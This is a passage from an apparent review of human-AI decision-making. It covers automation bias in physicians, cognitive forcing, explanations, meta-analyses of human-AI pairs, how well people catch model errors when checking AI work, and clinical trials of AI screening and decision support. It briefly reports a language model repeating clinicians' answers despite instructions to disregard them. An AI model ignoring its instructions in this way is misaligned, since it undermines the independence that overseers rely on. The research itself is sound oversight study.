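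In another study, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (npj Digital Medicine, November 2026), researchers made the AI less accurate while physicians were using it. Neely (2026) reports in *A human in the loop is not a control* that 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the AI's help as its accuracy fell in steps from 90% to 60%, then 50% and finally zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six of them (12.5%) volunteered that the system had got worse, and 37.5% said so when asked directly.

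The physicians were 58% accurate with an AI that was always wrong, so they must have rejected its advice in most cases, since following it every time would have scored zero. Yet most of them did not report that the AI had deteriorated. People can apparently disagree with a system repeatedly without concluding that it is broken. Neely reports that the researchers favour monitoring by the organisation that deploys the system, which can look for patterns across thousands of decisions that no individual sees.

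In the final step, the researchers changed the AI's accuracy and also deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues, which may have made the cases harder regardless of the AI's advice. Bad advice may therefore not explain all of the fall from 81% to 58%.

### Judging before seeing the advice

A common proposal, which researchers call cognitive forcing, is to make people record their own judgement before they see the AI's answer. This makes them examine the case themselves and gives them something to compare the advice with.

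One group in the heart-sound study made their own judgement before seeing the AI's answer, and this did not improve their performance. In the final block, where the AI was always wrong, they were right 52% of the time, while physicians who saw the AI's answer first were right 65% of the time. This is strange, because an independent first judgement ought to help most when the AI is wrong.

One possible reason is that committing to a judgement first only helps if that judgement is good. If the sounds and images did not match, physicians may have had little confidence in their first answer and given it up when the AI disagreed. Committing first also does not help physicians who start out wrong, because when there are only two possible answers, an AI that is always wrong will agree with them. These are guesses, and with only 48 physicians, much of a 13-point gap between two groups could also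 be due to chance.

In the knee and heart-trace experiments described earlier, doctors who answered first resisted wrong advice but also rejected most of the right advice. Of the remedies researchers have tested, judging first is the only one with evidence that it can reduce over-reliance merely by making people use all advice less.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, directly tested the effect of order with 70 American physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. In one group, 27 physicians could read the AI's analysis of a case before giving their own. In the other, 43 physicians first answered using ordinary reference sources, then pasted the case and their answers into the system, read its analysis, and revised or kept their answers. The system could also summarise where the two analyses agreed and disagreed.

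The physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's advice before answering and 82% when they saw it afterward. Without the AI they scored 75%, based on the second group's initial answers, and the AI alone scored 87%. The three-point difference could be chance, since the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the part that would affect a patient, the group that saw the AI's advice first scored 8.9 points higher. The AI did better than the unaided physicians, so they stood to gain by accepting its advice, and those who had already committed to an answer may have accepted less of it.

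Everett and colleagues did not plant any errors in the AI's advice. Their trial therefore measures the disadvantage of having physicians answer before they see the advice when it is mostly good, but not the benefit when it is bad. Even without planted errors, physicians who answered first sometimes did worse after consulting the AI. Their score for diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases and rose in 52.

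The order affected the AI as well. In the trial mentioned earlier, the model repeated all of the clinician's diagnoses far more often when it answered second. It also repeated all of their proposed next steps in 52% of sampled cases, compared with 24% when it answered first. The model was sometimes influenced despite instructions to disregard what the clinician had written. So asking physicians to judge first protected their independence but reduced the AI's. Designers could probably avoid this by having the model analyse the case before it receives the physician's answer.

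### Warnings and displayed confidence

Skitka and colleagues used the same cockpit task in a second experiment, with 144 students, to test ways of reducing errors. Telling students they must verify every instruction did not significantly reduce errors, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen or having a second crew member share the monitoring. Only teaching students about the two kinds of automation error helped. Students with this training followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after normal training.

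The training did not reduce the number of unannounced events that students missed. This makes sense, since nothing on the screen prompts people to check when the aid misses an event. The experiment also did not show whether the trained students rejected more of the aid's correct instructions.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tried telling physicians which recommendations to doubt. Seventy-two physicians trained in AI each assessed six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the physicians also saw a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a numerical rating and traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The ratings were averages from three other language models.

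Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Unlike a general warning, a signal that varies from case to case can direct people's scrutiny to the recommendations that need it, but a single average cannot show whether this happened. If the average covers all six cases, physicians could have improved by 15 points on the flawed recommendations and not changed on the sound ones. They could also have improved by 20 points on the flawed ones and lost about five on the sound ones because they had become more suspicious. The second result would be much worse in a clinic, where most recommendations should be sound.

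The planted errors may also have made the ratings look better than they would be in practice. The researchers had altered ChatGPT's recommendations themselves, so the other three models had no reason to make the same mistakes. They may be more likely to share the errors that ChatGPT makes on its own, since language models often failed on the same problems in the programming experiments described earlier. Models that share an error will approve it. A fair test of this remedy would use errors that a model made on its own.

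### Explanations

An explanation might help people judge advice by letting them check its reasoning. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues had 101 American radiologists each diagnose 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. Some had no AI, and the others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left the model's natural errors in place.

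Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. Accuracy was 5.0 points higher with the plain diagnosis and 2.5 points higher with the list, but neither difference was significant. The next table shows how often the radiologists' diagnoses matched the AI's first choice. It gives a range where the rate depended on whether the accompanying explanation was correct.

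| Format | AI's first choice right | Radiologists matched it when it was right | Radiologists matched it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

With the list, radiologists followed more of the wrong advice and less of the right advice. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options can look like a complete set, so doctors stop thinking of others.

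They conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians spot the AI's errors. The table supports this when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list, but not when it is compared with the plain diagnosis. Radiologists accepted wrong advice about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with hardly any explanation. Step-by-step reasoning had an advantage because the model gave correct advice more often in this format and radiologists accepted correct advice more often.

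Step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage when the researchers looked only at cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, but it kept its advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct. The wrong advice also came from only four to seven cases per format, not all the same across formats, so a few unusual patients could have changed the figures considerably.

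Step-by-step reasoning seems not to have reduced over-reliance compared with a plain diagnosis. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* similarly concludes that explanations do not consistently prevent automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer more when advice is harder to verify. An explanation should therefore help most when it points to something the doctor can check quickly, such as a particular spot on a scan, and least when it only makes the advice sound better reasoned.

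### How far the results apply to practice

Wrong advice was far more common in most of these experiments than it should be in a working clinic. It made up half of the recommendations given to the flawed-advice groups in both trials by Qazi and colleagues, and 30% of the later suggestions in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment. Researchers need high rates to collect enough errors from a few dozen busy doctors, but the rate of wrong advice can determine whether a remedy appears to work.

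Suppose a warning reduces the share of wrong advice that people follow from 40% to 30%, and the share of right advice they follow from 90% to 85%. Assume that people are right whenever they reject wrong advice and wrong whenever they reject right advice. In a trial where half of the advice is wrong, the warning prevents errors in 5% of cases and causes them in 2.5%, so accuracy rises by 2.5 points. In a clinic where only a tenth of the advice is wrong, the same warning prevents errors in 1% of cases and causes them in 4.5%, so accuracy falls by 3.5 points. To predict this fall, researchers have to report separately how the warning changes the share of right advice and the share of wrong advice that people follow.

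High error rates may also change how people behave, though it is hard to say by how much. Participants who notice several mistakes may become more careful than a clinician who has not seen one for weeks. The experiments would then underestimate how likely people are to follow a given piece of wrong advice in practice, even though they exaggerate how often wrong advice occurs.

The measured rate of over-reliance also depends on which errors the experimenters plant, because they can choose a mistake that any doctor should catch or one that would fool most specialists. Alberdi and colleagues avoided this problem by using real failures, but could not fully separate the software's influence from the difficulty of the cases. An experimenter could combine the advantages of both methods by collecting a system's real errors and randomly assigning readers to see either those errors or no advice.

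Vignettes leave out much of what doctors do. The descriptions in Spitzer and colleagues' study averaged 55 words. Whoever writes a vignette has already decided which facts matter, whereas a doctor at work has to find them by asking questions, examining the patient and ordering tests. Each of these steps gives the doctor another chance to notice that the AI is wrong. But a clinician with a full waiting room may spend less than the roughly ten minutes per case that Everett and colleagues' physicians took.

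In these experiments, no patient suffered if a participant followed wrong advice. People might be more careful when someone could die, although Mosier and colleagues found that pilots held accountable for their performance did no better. Participants also know that researchers are watching them, which may make them more careful than they are at work. Alberdi and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists' accuracy in reading test mammograms correlated only weakly with their accuracy in clinical work, so a doctor who catches the planted errors in an experiment will not necessarily catch real ones.

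Neely suggests testing people during their ordinary work by slipping known errors into the cases they review and measuring how many they catch. This would preserve the normal workload and, if the errors were rare enough, the normal level of suspicion. In medicine, someone would have to remove every planted error before it could affect a patient's care.

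## Experiments that compare person, machine and pair

To find out whether a hospital would do best with a doctor, an AI or both together, researchers run the same task all three ways and compare the results. Experiments with planted errors measure how strongly wrong advice sways people, but not which of the three works best.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes two ways a pair can succeed. "Human augmentation" means the pair does better than the person alone. "Human-AI synergy", or complementarity, means it does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. In one experiment the paper discusses, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, and the AI was right 73% of the time. People who saw the AI's predictions were right 69% of the time, which was much better than people alone but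 worse than if they had always followed the AI.

The comparison that matters depends on the alternatives to pairing a doctor with an AI. If doctors now work unaided and the law doesn't let an AI decide alone, a hospital needs to know whether the pair does better than the doctor alone. If the AI could decide alone, the hospital also needs to compare the pair with the doctor or the AI, whichever does better alone, to find out whether the doctor adds anything.

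### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues screened 5,126 papers and found 74, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported results for the person, the machine and the pair. These papers covered 106 experiments and gave 370 effect sizes. To compare different tasks on one scale, the researchers used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation of the scores. If participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of −0.23 would mean that the pair scored 2.3 points lower.

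| Comparison | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were stronger than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was stronger than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, for choosing among fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
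| The same, for creating text, images or other content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

On average, people did better with AI than alone, but the pair did worse than its better member alone. The average of −0.23 combines gains in experiments where people were stronger with losses in those where the AI was stronger, so it depends on how many of each kind researchers ran.

The hotel-review researchers also tested people on identifying birds, with the same interface and an AI that was again right 73% of the time. People alone were right 81% of the time, and people working with the AI were right 90% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. The arithmetic behind the "dominance trap" may also explain part of the pattern, since overruling an AI is more often a mistake when the AI is more accurate than the person.

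Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference. Results varied widely between experiments, and the measured differences between tasks and partners explain only some of that variation. Comparing the pair with whichever partner scored higher may also exaggerate the average shortfall. If the person and the AI are equally good, one will score higher by chance in any given experiment, and a pair that is equally good will then seem worse than that partner.

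Most of these experiments predate today's language models, but the pattern has held up since. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated meta-analysis by the same group, covers 1,955 effect sizes and puts the pair's advantage over people alone at g = 0.53. Only 171 of the effect sizes came with a score for the AI alone, so the rest, more than 90%, cannot show whether the person contributed anything that the AI lacked. In those 171, the pair did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.35 (95% interval 0.18 to 0.52).

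In individual experiments, the pair can still outperform both the person and the machine. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who decided how much stock to order with a language model's help scored about 10% higher than the better of the person alone and the model alone. Both the person and the model also had recommendations from a conventional planning algorithm when working alone.

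### Whether people had a chance to learn

Working well with an AI may take practice, which most of these experiments did not allow. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the same 74 studies and recorded whether participants could learn from experience. The typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback. Only ten studies had conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case.

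Pairs did slightly better than their stronger member in studies with feedback (g = 0.12) and slightly worse in studies without it (g = −0.17), but neither result was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its advice. Pairs then did worse than their stronger member without feedback (g = −0.31) and better with it (g = 0.30), though the interval for the latter ran from −0.18 to 0.48. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only when people can learn from outcomes whether to believe them.

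The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. The result for explanations with feedback comes from 24 effect sizes, and no study randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. Feedback also doesn't guarantee learning. In the experiments by Vinas and colleagues described earlier, doctors saw after every case whether the patient recovered, yet still ended up believing meaningless labels. Many clinicians get much poorer feedback. A radiologist who wrongly clears a mammogram may not find out for years, if ever.

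### No average effect, but not no effect

An average effect near zero can mean that the AI changed nothing, or that it helped in some cases and did harm in others. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, looked for such a mix of help and harm in the British study of marking software described earlier, which had originally found no significant effect overall. Each of the 50 readers had examined all 180 mammograms once with the software's marks and once without, in random order.

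The reanalysis measured the difficulty of each of the 60 cancers by the proportion of unaided readers who missed it. It measured each reader's skill by the share of cancers they recalled without the software minus the share of healthy women they recalled. With the software, the 44 weaker readers recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers (95% interval 0.3 to 2.8), but the six strongest readers recalled 14.5 points fewer of the 15 difficult ones (3.4 to 25.7).

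That is about 32 more decisions to recall a cancer in the first group and 13 fewer in the second, out of some 3,000 readings of cancers in the whole study. In a clinic with more difficult cancers or more expert readers, the software could do more harm than good. It was also weakest on the difficult cancers, where readers most needed help. It correctly marked only four of those 15, compared with 37 of the 45 easier ones.

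The harm to expert readers is surprising and rests on little data. Povyakalo and colleagues call their analysis exploratory. They chose the dividing lines after seeing where the effects appeared, and only six readers counted as experts. If wrong marks had misled those readers, the harm should have shown up among the cancers that the software failed to mark correctly, but the effect was not significant for those cancers alone. Still, the later experiment with the same software, in which readers saw many more of its failures, also suggests that the software could make readers miss cancers.

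In the radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, introduced earlier as evidence of correlation neglect, the AI's predictions also helped in some cases and did harm in others. Each radiologist read chest X-rays under four conditions, with or without the AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI had only the X-ray, so the history gave radiologists information that the AI lacked, and it reduced their average error by 4%.

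The AI's predictions could have reduced it too. One measure of accuracy is the chance of ranking a patient who has the condition above one who does not, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AI scored 0.85, and combining its predictions with the radiologists' own judgements in the best possible way would have scored 0.88. To see why the radiologists missed this gain, the researchers fitted an equation to their answers:

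log-odds with AI = 0.26 × AI's evidence + 0.88 × log-odds without AI

The AI's evidence is the logarithm of the factor by which its prediction raises or lowers the odds compared with an average patient. Someone who combined the information correctly would give both terms a weight of 1, but would count only the part of the AI's evidence that was new to them. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of about a quarter, but counted all of it as new.

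Suppose 10% of patients have a condition and the AI gives one patient a 30% chance of it, almost four times the average odds. A radiologist has already noticed a faint shadow and put the chance at 20%. The equation predicts that they will raise their estimate to about 30%. If the AI's prediction was based on the same shadow, the estimate should have stayed at 20%, and most of the increase comes from counting the shadow twice. Such double counting helps explain why uncertain predictions did harm. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their own estimates, although the best use of the evidence would have lowered them.

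Even so, 48% of the radiologists improved on average with the AI. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, used the same data to study which radiologists benefited, counting a radiologist as right when their probability fell on the same side of 50% as the experts'. Over 15 types of finding, average accuracy was 90.1% without the AI and 90.6% with it. Less accurate radiologists gained more when calibration, meaning how well their confidence matched their accuracy, was held equal, and better-calibrated radiologists gained more when accuracy was held equal. A typical difference between radiologists in either trait corresponded to a difference in gain of only about 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points. The calibration result makes sense, because a doctor who knows how often they are wrong has a better idea of when to accept help.

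### People and models on the same 3,957 questions

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, by Sander Lanbo Shi, Miranda Christ and colleagues, reports the largest direct measurement of error dependence. They collected 3,957 questions that come up when people check the work of AI systems, such as whether a message is deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a task or whether a factual claim is true. They chose question sets that were difficult for models, so the accuracies below are a poor guide to how often people or models are right in general.

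The 416 raters were crowdworkers recruited online, not specialists. For each question, the researchers took the most common answer from three raters as the committee's answer. Without AI, the committees were right on 62.5% of questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic, was right on 65.3%. On 12.7% of questions the committee was right and Claude was wrong, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right on 78.0%.

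That is a large possible gain, but it would have been larger if the errors had been independent. Shi and colleagues measure this dependence as excess joint error, which is the same quantity as the covariance in the reliability models. The committees were wrong on 37.5% of questions and Sonnet on 34.7%, so independent errors would have coincided on 13.0%. Both were wrong on 22.0%, an excess of 9.0 percentage points. With independent errors, people could have corrected Sonnet on 21.7% of all questions instead of 12.7%, and perfect selection would have reached 87.0%.

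People were still more useful partners for a model than another model was. On the questions held back for testing, the correlation between people and models was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The committees were no more accurate than either model. But choosing the correct answer whenever either a committee or one of these models had it would have given 78% to 79% accuracy, compared with 75% for the two models together. Someone who chooses a second checker by accuracy alone could therefore choose the less useful one.

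### What happened when people saw the model's answers

Other raters answered the same questions with help. In one format, Sonnet gave three possible answers, each with a short reason. The raters saw them in random order and did not know which one Sonnet preferred. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7%. But the committees' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions that Sonnet got wrong when answering alone, and rose by 7.3 points on those it got right.

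The next table works out the joint results from these figures.

| | People without help | People shown Sonnet's three answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 49.8% | 54.6% |
| Only people right | 12.7% | 7.1% |
| Only Sonnet right | 15.5% | 10.7% |
| Both wrong | 22.0% | 27.6% |
| Excess joint error | 9.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Error correlation | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| Best possible result from choosing between them | 78.0% | 72.4% |

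When people had help, their errors resembled Sonnet's about as closely as Gemini's errors did. People remained almost as accurate as before, but they lost nearly half of their ability to correct Sonnet's errors.

In the other format, Gemini split each question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. Overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

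The groups of raters came from separate studies, and the records do not show that the researchers assigned people to groups at random, so the groups may have differed in ability. But a less able group should have done worse on all questions, whereas the groups with help did worse where the model was wrong and better where it was right. The models' influence is the most likely explanation, though the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Doctors might respond differently, since they know far more about their cases than crowdworkers know about these questions.

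### Why choosing by confidence did not help

If seeing the model's answers damages people's judgement, people and the model can answer separately, and a rule can then choose between their answers. Computer scientists call this routing, or deferral when uncertain cases go from the AI to a person. Shi and colleagues tried rules such as taking the more confident answer, or using the people's answer when the model's confidence fell below a threshold.

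One study tested 260 combinations of question set, model, type of help and way of measuring confidence. Even when the researchers picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single source. Choosing the rule in advance would probably have given a worse result.

Handing a question to people helps only if they are right and the model is wrong, and it does harm in the reverse case. A rule for choosing which questions to hand over therefore has to predict who will be right when they disagree. But the model's confidence mostly reflects how difficult a question is, and difficult questions tend to be difficult for both. If a model is right on 40% of the questions where it is least confident, and people are also right on 40% of them, handing those questions over does not improve accuracy, even though the rule has correctly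 identified the model's weakest answers.

Confidence was not a very good guide to correctness either. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Sonnet's stated confidence scored 0.73 at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, Gemini's scored 0.68, and agreement among the three raters scored 0.64. Rescaling the confidence figures improved calibration but did not reliably make it easier to tell which answers were wrong.

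Confident errors do the most damage to this approach. If a model gives the same wrong answer five times out of five, a rule based on its consistency will keep that answer even when all three people disagree. Of the 3,163 test questions, people got 418 right that Gemini got wrong. Choosing the more self-consistent side recovered 86 of them. Accuracy rose by less than one point, so the rule must also have replaced about 60 of Gemini's right answers with wrong ones. Another rule avoided these losses by choosing Gemini every time, so the people's answers had no effect.

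### Whether to keep the person

If an AI is more accurate than both a person and the pair, the obvious response is to let the AI decide alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that where the AI is already stronger, adding a person has repeatedly made decisions worse unless someone deliberately designed the collaboration. This is a fair summary of the averages, and keeping a person in the process does real harm if that person mostly replaces right answers with wrong ones.

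Agarwal and colleagues used their data to calculate who should handle each case, given the AI's prediction and the cost of a radiologist's time. The best plan gave most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who did not see the AI's prediction, and few to a radiologist who did. If radiologists correctly combined the prediction with their own information, the best plan would show it to them much more often. The limited role for the pair therefore partly reflects how radiologists currently use AI predictions, which training might change.

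Defenders of human review reply that average accuracy gives every mistake the same weight. For example, an AI might make 200 errors in 10,000 cases, including ten errors that would each kill a patient. If a doctor reviews its decisions, catches eight of the ten fatal errors and no others, and changes 60 right answers into minor mistakes, the pair makes 252 errors. The pair is less accurate than the AI alone, but two patients die instead of ten.

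The experiments can't rule out that a doctor is worth keeping to catch rare, fatal errors. A typical experiment of 30 cases has about a 3% chance of including a failure that happens once in 1,000 cases, and Vaccaro and colleagues limit their conclusion to the aspects of performance that researchers measured. But the argument only works if the doctor catches the fatal errors, and there is good reason to doubt that. The students in the cockpit simulation often missed the rare events that their aid failed to announce, and the crowdworkers who saw a model's answers corrected fewer of its mistakes. Anyone who keeps a person for the sake of rare failures needs to measure how many of those failures the person catches.

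Another approach is to collect judgements from people and AI independently, then combine them statistically. Berger and colleagues note that this does produce synergy, which usually doesn't happen when people see the AI's advice. Their finding fits the radiology data, where the best combination would have beaten the AI alone. However, this approach takes as much human time as unaided work, and someone still has to find a combination rule that works on new cases. The failure of the confidence rules shows that this can be difficult.

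People and AI could also handle different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that divided the work in advance. Their average result was positive (g = 0.22), but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87. Shi and colleagues suggest showing people the evidence an AI has found without its verdict, and cite an earlier fact-checking study in which this helped people judge when to rely on the AI. People would then reach their own conclusion with some of the benefit of the AI's search, though what the AI failed to find could still mislead them.

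Assigning each case to either the AI or a radiologist, as in Agarwal and colleagues' plan, saves more time because nobody reads the cases that the AI decides, but it also means that nobody can correct the AI when it is confident and wrong. A hospital using this plan could have radiologists read a random sample of those cases without seeing the AI's answer, to estimate how many confident errors went uncorrected.

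## Trials and records from working clinics

Studies in working clinics, unlike the experiments described so far, follow clinicians for months as they treat real patients, with their usual workload and mix of cases. Researchers can also track what happens to the patients, such as whether a woman who got the all-clear developed cancer a year later.

These studies usually lack a record of what the clinician would have decided alone, so nobody can sort the cases into the eight outcomes described earlier. A randomised trial partly solves this problem by giving some patients AI-supported care and others ordinary care. The difference between the groups shows whether AI-supported care as a whole reduces errors, but not which decisions the AI changed.

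Some studies run an AI in a clinic without letting it affect anyone's care, which keeps the human decisions independent. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports one such study of Google's mammography system, covering 9,266 cases at 12 NHS sites. The live cases differed enough from the earlier ones that the system's threshold needed resetting. Studies like this can reveal problems with the AI, but they can't show how staff would respond to its advice.

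### Breast screening: from marked images to sorted worklists

More than 83% of American facilities adopted the older marking software. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite a study by Fenton and colleagues of what happened after clinics introduced it. The clinics found more in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue, but the increase from 1.17 to 1.57 per 1,000 mammograms could have been chance. They did not find more invasive cancers. Other studies found more false positives and higher costs, and Lång and colleagues conclude that the benefits did not justify using the software in screening.

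With that software, a radiologist still read every image, so the software could add to radiologists' work but not reduce it. MASAI, the Swedish trial, used a newer AI system to decide how much human attention each examination received. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists without AI. The system scored each examination in the AI group from 1 to 10. The table shows what happened to the 39,690 women in the trial's first analysis who received a score.

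| AI score | Radiologists | Marks shown | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | No | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | One | Yes | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | Yes | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

Radiologists could see the AI's score in their worklist. They first read each image without the AI's marks, then read it again with the marks if the score was 8 or above. When an examination went to two radiologists, the second also saw the first one's assessment. Only the AI's judgement was therefore independent of the others.

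Lång and colleagues chose this design to take advantage of the bias that AI introduces. They expected radiologists who knew the score to recall fewer healthy women with low scores and to miss fewer cancers among women with high ones. They also told radiologists to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false positive. The radiologists still used their own judgement. They recalled only 189 of the 490 women in this group, and 136 of those recalled had cancer.

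The AI group needed 46,345 readings, 44% fewer than the 83,231 in the standard-reading group. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that, over the whole trial, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading. The false positive rate was about the same in both groups.

Lång and colleagues infer from the unchanged false positive rate that seeing the scores and marks did not cause harmful automation bias. But that rate measures only needless recalls, so it cannot show whether radiologists dismissed cancers because the scores were low. It could also stay the same if high scores caused more false alarms and low scores prevented an equal number.

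Follow-up gives a better test of missed cancers because it counts interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a screening that found nothing and before the next one. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports 82 interval cancers among 53,043 women in the AI group and 93 among 52,872 in the other group, and calls this a 12% reduction. But the 95% confidence interval that Gommers and colleagues give runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial did not establish that AI-supported screening reduces interval cancers. It did show that any increase was below 20%, the limit the researchers had set in advance. This result is still valuable because AI-supported screening needs little more than half the readings.

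A large reduction in interval cancers was never likely, because some grow quickly or do not show on a mammogram. *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation* (Gommers, 2026) cites estimates that only 14% to 35% of interval cancers were missed by radiologists at the previous screening.

The rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5%, mentioned earlier, is harder to interpret than it seems. Sensitivity here means the cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus interval cancers.

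| | AI-supported | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Total | 420 | 355 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, so most of the extra 65 in the AI group were probably cancers that would otherwise have stayed unnoticed until the next screening or later. Finding some of them early may save lives, while others might never have caused harm. Both kinds raise the measured sensitivity. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4% (338/431). MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the cancers found were harmless.

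MASAI changed both the software and the workflow, so its results don't show how much each contributed to the improvement. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which the AI worked as an independent third reader and could send cases to a consensus meeting. This workflow also did better than conventional reading. Radiologists worked independently of the AI in ScreenTrustCAD but, by design, not in MASAI, so either approach can succeed. In both studies, unlike with the older marks, a high AI score led to more human attention.

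### A language model in Kenyan clinic records

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a language-model assistant in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who train for three years and often have no senior colleague to consult, provide most of the care there. The assistant used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check what the officer entered in the patient's record. It showed green if it found no problem, yellow for a minor one and red for a critical one, along with advice that the officer could ignore.

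The researchers randomly assigned officers rather than patients, because an officer could apply what they learned from the assistant in one visit to later visits without it. They gave 52 officers the assistant and had 51 work without it. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription. Physicians judged each case without knowing which group the patient was in.

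Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the assistant group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds ratio favoured the assistant at 0.77, but the 95% interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08. The adjustment mattered because the mix of clinics differed between the groups. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the assistant group and 401 to the other. The results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of failures, which would have been a very large effect.

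The researchers recorded 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, and reviewers attributed none of them to the assistant. This result is weak evidence about rare harms. According to Agweyu and colleagues, detecting a modest difference in hospital admissions and deaths could require more than 100,000 patients.

In a review of 1,000 red alerts, physicians judged 918 mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and only 42 at all unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The reviewers considered the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases. At least 674 of these involved advice that the reviewers had not judged unsafe or inappropriate, so the main problem was probably under-reliance. However, officers may have had reasons they did not record, such as a patient who could not afford a test.

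These alerts come closer than most field data to recording the officer's own decision, because the assistant reacted to what the officer had already entered. A sample of red alerts can reveal warnings that officers rejected, but it leaves out every case where the officer made a serious mistake and the assistant showed green.

Physicians who reviewed 2,000 visits gave higher ratings to the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes of officers who had the assistant. But these officers could copy its suggestions into the record, so a better note does not necessarily mean the patient received better care.

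An earlier observational study of an almost identical tool, covering about 40,000 visits in the same clinics, reported fewer diagnostic and treatment errors and better records. The trial does not contradict this, because 98% of patients avoided treatment failure even without the assistant, so a tool could prevent many errors while changing the outcome for only a few people. A drop in recorded errors is therefore not enough to show that patients are better off.

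### A stethoscope that doctors seldom used

The Kenyan assistant ran automatically, but a British GP has to choose to use an AI stethoscope. Health Tech World's *AI stethoscope detects serious heart conditions faster in primary care, study finds* (2026) describes TRICORDER, a year-long trial covering 205 practices and more than 1.5 million registered patients. The device checks for signs of heart failure, abnormal heart rhythms and valve disease.

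Doctors diagnosed nearly twice as many new cases of heart failure in patients they examined with the device as in patients they did not, and three times as many irregular rhythms. Yet the trial found no significant overall increase in heart failure diagnoses. Doctors used the device for nearly 13,000 examinations, fewer than one for every 100 registered patients. Some practices used it less over time because it added steps to the appointment and did not work well with their record systems.

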